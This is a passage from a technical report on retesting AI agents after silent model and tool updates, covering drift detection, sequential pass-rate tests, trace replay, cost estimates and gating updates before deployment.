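The last three tools changed when the team reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. The servers depend on a library that checks inputs, and their developers had allowed a wide range of its versions. The reinstallation apparently picked a different version, which changed the wording of the error messages. The change did no harm, but it shows that pinning a tool's version keeps only the tool's own code the same. The libraries it uses may still change, and so can any online service it calls. A lockfile, which records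 the exact version of every library, would have prevented the change in the three reinstalled tools but not the documentation tool's drift.

Probes can also miss changes. If a tool starts to give wrong answers on 5% of inputs, 32 random probes have an 81% chance of catching at least one wrong answer. If only 0.1% of inputs are affected, the chance is 3%. In another experiment, the team replaced an agent's tools with versions that returned wrong values. These values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. In those 9 tasks, the wrong values came from two tools with faults that none of the recorded inputs could trigger.

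A harmful change may not appear in the answers. If the office agent's email tool began to send a copy of every message to a stranger, it could still return the usual confirmation. Tools with side effects also need a sandbox for probing, since otherwise each probe of the email tool, for example, would send a real email.

### What an alarm tells the owner

An alarm means that earlier test results may no longer apply, but it doesn't describe the new behaviour. When Stability Monitor flagged a model at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, though the model itself may not have changed. The log-probability detector can't distinguish new hardware from a new model either. After an alarm, the office agent might leak more data, refuse more requests or behave as before, and the owner has to test it again to find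 out.

A barrier that doesn't depend on the changed part, such as the mail server's filter, still works. The old traces accurately record what the earlier agent did, but they no longer prove what the current one can do.

The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. For example, a new safety filter that acts only on requests about payments would not change the answer to "x". The model detectors also bypass the agent's own memory and saved skills, so they wouldn't detect changes the agent had made to either.

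All of these methods need a record from before the change. An owner who starts monitoring today can't find out whether the model has changed since last month's tests. The owner should therefore collect the baseline answers, tool definitions and probe results when the tests are run.

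## Can testing keep pace with updates?

The owner has to test the agent again after a change. Whether they can keep doing this depends on how long a retest takes and how much it costs, relative to the time until the next change.

### How often something changes

Suppose the office agent uses one model and ten tool servers. If each server changes once a month, some part of the agent changes about every three days. If the changes come at random times, the chance that nothing changes during a test lasting $t$ days is about $e^{-t/3}$. The table applies this to tests for one rare harm, at ChainFuzzer's speed of one tool call per second and with five calls per run:

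| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate of harm | Testing time | Chance that nothing changes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4 hours | 94% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 42 hours | 56% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 17 days | 0.3% |

Running many copies of the agent at once would shorten the tests but wouldn't make them cheaper.

Monthly changes are realistic for active servers. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 515 MCP servers with 9,273 published versions, or about 18 each. MCP dates from late 2024, so the average is roughly one version a month, though a few very active servers may account for many of the versions. Bharti found a lower rate in the public registry, where 11.9% of entries changed in 30 days. At that rate, ten servers would produce about one change every 25 days, not counting changes to tool definitions.

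Models change less often than tool servers. DeepSeek's alias, for example, moved to a new release about every two months. The office agent's owner might therefore have three days to three weeks between changes, depending mostly on which tool servers the agent uses.

### What an ordinary update does

Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1% by the latest version of the 515 servers. Liu and colleagues grouped the changes they saw into 11 kinds. Four affect whole tools, such as adding or replacing one, four affect parameters, and three affect only the descriptions.

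The team then measured how such changes affect agents. They had Claude Opus 4.5 play the developer and update 123 servers, making one kind of change per round while keeping the old functions working. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds. A judge model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10:

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
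|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

In one task, a user wanted the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent got a full list with one call. The updated tool still accepted city names, but its description now mentioned another tool that could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only one station in each city and missed the other trains.

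It isn't clear that updates generally make agents worse. When Liu and colleagues tested three leading models on 50 real past versions of servers, the models scored 4–12% lower than on the current versions. The agents therefore did better after the real updates, although the team takes this result as confirmation of its simulated ones. Both results probably arose because the team wrote the tasks for the current tools, so any other version suited the tasks less well. The experiments show that an update can change an agent's behaviour without breaking anything, so an owner still needs to retest the agent even if the tool works.

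### Pass, fail or undecided

An agent that passes 90% of its runs will sometimes fail a test without having got worse. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's system, therefore runs each test scenario many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval meets the required rate, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "undecided" otherwise. Suppose the owner requires 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs:

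| Runs | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79–96% | Undecided |
| 100 | 83–94% | Undecided |
| 200 | 85.1–93.4% | Pass |

A sequential test can often decide sooner, because the tester checks the evidence after every run. AgentAssay uses a method by the statistician Abraham Wald. To tell a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, the tester keeps a running total:

- Each pass adds $\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx -0.12$.
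- Each failure adds $\ln(0.2/0.1) \approx 0.69$.

The total measures how much better an 80% pass rate explains the results than a 90% one does. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop, the tester accepts the agent when the total falls to −2.25 and rejects it when the total reaches 2.89. Twenty passes in a row are enough to accept the agent, and five failures in a row to reject it. If the true rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test with the same risks.

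Comparing two versions takes more runs, because neither pass rate is known exactly. If the old rate is $p_b$, the new rate is $p_c$ and the drop between them is $\delta$, each version needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[\,p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

runs for the same two risks. For a drop from 90% to 80%, that is 215 runs of each version.

Testing many scenarios also produces more false alarms. With 50 scenarios and a 5% false-alarm risk on each, an unchanged agent has a 92% chance of failing at least one. AgentAssay corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each scenario, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed to detect the same drop.

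### What a check costs

Bhardwaj estimates that a check takes about 100 runs per scenario. For 50 scenarios, at an assumed price of $5–15 per run, that comes to $25,000–75,000. An owner who repeated the check after each of ten server updates in a month would spend at least $250,000.

The price per run is the weakest part of this estimate. Another example in the same paper assumes $0.15 per run, which lowers the cost of the check to $750. In the paper's experiment, 100 runs cost an average of 29 cents because the tasks were short. An owner should measure the cost of a typical run before deciding whether retesting is affordable.

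In that experiment, stopping early reduced the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. The experiment covered ten combinations of model and task, with 25 repetitions of each. Every run passed, so the running total always fell at the same rate and the test always stopped at about the same point. For an agent that passes 90% of its runs, stopping early would reduce the number of runs by only about half.

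AgentAssay also reduces each trace to a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Bhardwaj reports that this test had 86% power to detect changes, while pass-or-fail testing had none.

The idea is sound, since an agent can change how it works and still complete its tasks. But Bhardwaj didn't introduce any faults, and experiments that do are still in preparation. Every run passed, so pass-or-fail testing correctly showed no drop. The 86% is how often the fingerprint test reported a difference, but without known faults nobody can say how many of those reports were useful.

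### How often teams retest

In a July 2026 guide, Red Hat recommends running ordinary software tests on every code change but testing the live agent nightly, because live tests are too slow and expensive to run each time. Each query in the live tests runs eight times, and the agent must choose the right tools in a set share of those runs. If that share is 85%, for example, the agent must choose correctly in at least seven runs.

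Eight runs are too few to judge one query reliably. An agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time would fail on about one night in five, and one that had dropped to 70% would still pass on about one night in four. The owner can combine several nights, but if something changes every three days, each version gets only 24 runs per query. Pooling results across many queries helps detect a general decline, but it can hide a severe drop on one of them.

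### What recorded traces can test

Bhardwaj also reports a saving of 100% from checking recorded traces instead of running the agent. Recorded traces are enough to calculate coverage or find rule violations in the version that produced them. But Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking whether an update has made the agent worse requires new runs. The recorded traces can still serve as the old version's baseline for that comparison.

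Old traces are more useful when developers rerun part of the agent with them. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision. The developer can replay the run, taking some steps from the record and running others live with new code. In one recorded incident, a user asked for a trade worth about $1,000, and the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The developer can replay the model's mistaken request and check whether a corrected trading tool blocks it.

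For all six incidents in the study, the test failed with the faulty tool and passed with the corrected one. Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would catch in practice.

They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools. Tests built from the recordings could not have caught 110 of these changes, because the changes made no difference on the recorded inputs. Each recording tests only one input. A recording also contains the old model's decisions, so it can test a new tool but not a new model.

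### Which evidence survives

The owner doesn't have to rebuild everything after a change:

| Evidence | After a model change | After a tool change |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier outside the agent, such as the mail filter | Still holds | Still holds, unless the tool offers a way around it |
| Closure over tools and permissions | Still holds | Recompute it if the tool's effects may have changed |
| A recorded fault | Rerun it to see whether it remains | Rerun it if the change could affect it |
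| Clean runs and missing-mass estimates | Collect them again | Collect them again for the runs that the change can reach |

Clean runs are the most expensive evidence to replace.

### Retesting only what a change can reach

Kohl and colleagues recommend testing an agent after any change to its prompt, knowledge base, tools or model, with tests aimed at the changed part and its interactions. Developers of ordinary software can often trace which functions depend on the changed code, but a change to an agent can reach much further. A new model can affect every run. If the harness shows the model every tool description, a new description may influence even runs that never call that tool. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, adding tools and rewriting their descriptions were among the most damaging kinds of change.

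The reach is smaller if a tool's behaviour changes but its description doesn't. Until the agent first calls the tool, the model sees the same text as before, so runs that never call the tool are unaffected. Suppose the office agent's web search changes in this way, 4% of requests lead to a search, and the owner has 3,000 clean runs from before the change. The owner can reuse most of this evidence:

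1. The old runs still show that harm without a search occurs in at most 0.1% of all runs.
2. The owner randomly selects 300 recorded runs that included a search, replays each up to the first search, and lets the agent continue live.
3. If all 300 are clean, harm occurs in at most 1% of runs with a search, which is 0.04% of all runs.
4. The overall limit is 0.14%. The confidence is at least 90%, because each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong.

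This takes 300 partial runs instead of 3,000 complete ones. It requires that nothing else has changed and that the agent doesn't carry search results into later runs through its memory or files.

When a change could affect everything, the owner can at least start testing where problems seem most likely. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups test tasks on which the agent behaves similarly and gets similar results. After an update, it runs a few tasks from each group, looks for behaviour that was associated with failure in the old version, and ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse. On software repairs, this found the affected groups sooner than a random order did. The ranking depends on the same behaviour still being associated with failure, which is doubtful after a change of model because Cho and colleagues found that these associations vary from agent to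 agent.

### Comparing versions on a smaller set

Running each version on the same small set of tasks also saves money. The developers of OpenHands, a coding agent, can limit a 500-task benchmark to 50 or 200 tasks chosen at random. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses earlier traces to choose the tasks. The method groups tasks by how often the agent has solved them, turns the traces into vectors, and picks the tasks closest to the centre of each group.

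Using 10% of the tasks reduced the tokens needed for six runs from 3.44 billion to 345 million. The typical error in the estimated success rate was below five percentage points. The largest error was 8.6 points after a change of model or settings and 9.0 after a switch to a different agent, so testing on a small set of tasks could miss a considerable drop in the success rate.

The method is also poorly suited to finding rare harm, because it picks tasks near the centre of each group, where the agent behaved most typically. An owner worried about unusual behaviour would want the tasks at the edges. A fixed set also becomes less representative as users' requests change. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one that reflects changed conditions.

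One measure of drift is the share of requests for which two successive versions produce different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This measure needs a baseline, because the same version can produce different outcomes when it is given the same request twice. If an agent refuses a certain request in 10% of runs and answers it in the rest, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time.

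### Holding updates back

An owner can also keep using the old version until the new one has passed its tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that owners write down the behaviour they require, test each category of risk separately, and block any update that misses a threshold. Testing the categories separately prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. AgentAssay has a similar gate, which sends inconclusive results to a person.

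Chishti and colleagues tried the approach on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. The models' handling of structured data varied more than their database and login code. One database function passed every test one day and failed one the next. The team suggests this may reflect a silent update, but with so few runs, chance is an equally good explanation. The team leaves open how to set the thresholds, how many runs are enough and how to keep the cost down.

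A testing gate works only if the agent's owner can choose when to update. Owners can do this with a pinned model or a locally installed tool, but a remote server can change without notice. Delaying an update also has risks, because the update may fix a security flaw, and providers eventually withdraw old models.

Owners who can wait also have to decide how many changes to test together. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises changing one thing at a time, for example by testing a new model with the existing prompts before revising them. This makes a failure easy to explain, but ten server updates need ten checks. If the owner tests all ten together once a month, only one check is needed when it passes. If it fails because of a single update, the owner can find that update in at most four more checks by testing half of the remaining possibilities each time. Failures that occur only when two updates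 are combined take longer to trace.

### Will testing speed up with the models?

Testing may well keep pace with updates. Models already write test requests, generate unsafe scenarios and judge traces, so a new model can improve the tests as well as the agent. Faster models shorten each run, and falling prices make large tests affordable. If the price of a run fell from $15 to 15 cents, Bhardwaj's most expensive check would cost $750 instead of $75,000.

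Testing may fall behind updates, partly because ruling out a rare harm takes the same number of clean runs however capable the model is. Each run may also grow longer as agents take on larger tasks, and AISI's hacking tests suggest that finding an agent's full ability takes a large token budget. Tool developers can also use better models, and may release updates more often.

People also still have to do some of the work. Red Hat advises reviewing the expected results whenever the tools, prompts or model change. If an agent gets new tools every week, it recommends waiting until the agent is more stable before writing such tests, because they would go out of date too quickly to be worth the effort.

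For the office agent, testing can probably keep pace with changes in common behaviour. Running 50 scenarios 215 times each would take about 15 hours at ChainFuzzer's speed, well within the three days between updates. The test for rare harm would take 17 days, so it would have to run about six times faster to finish by the next update.
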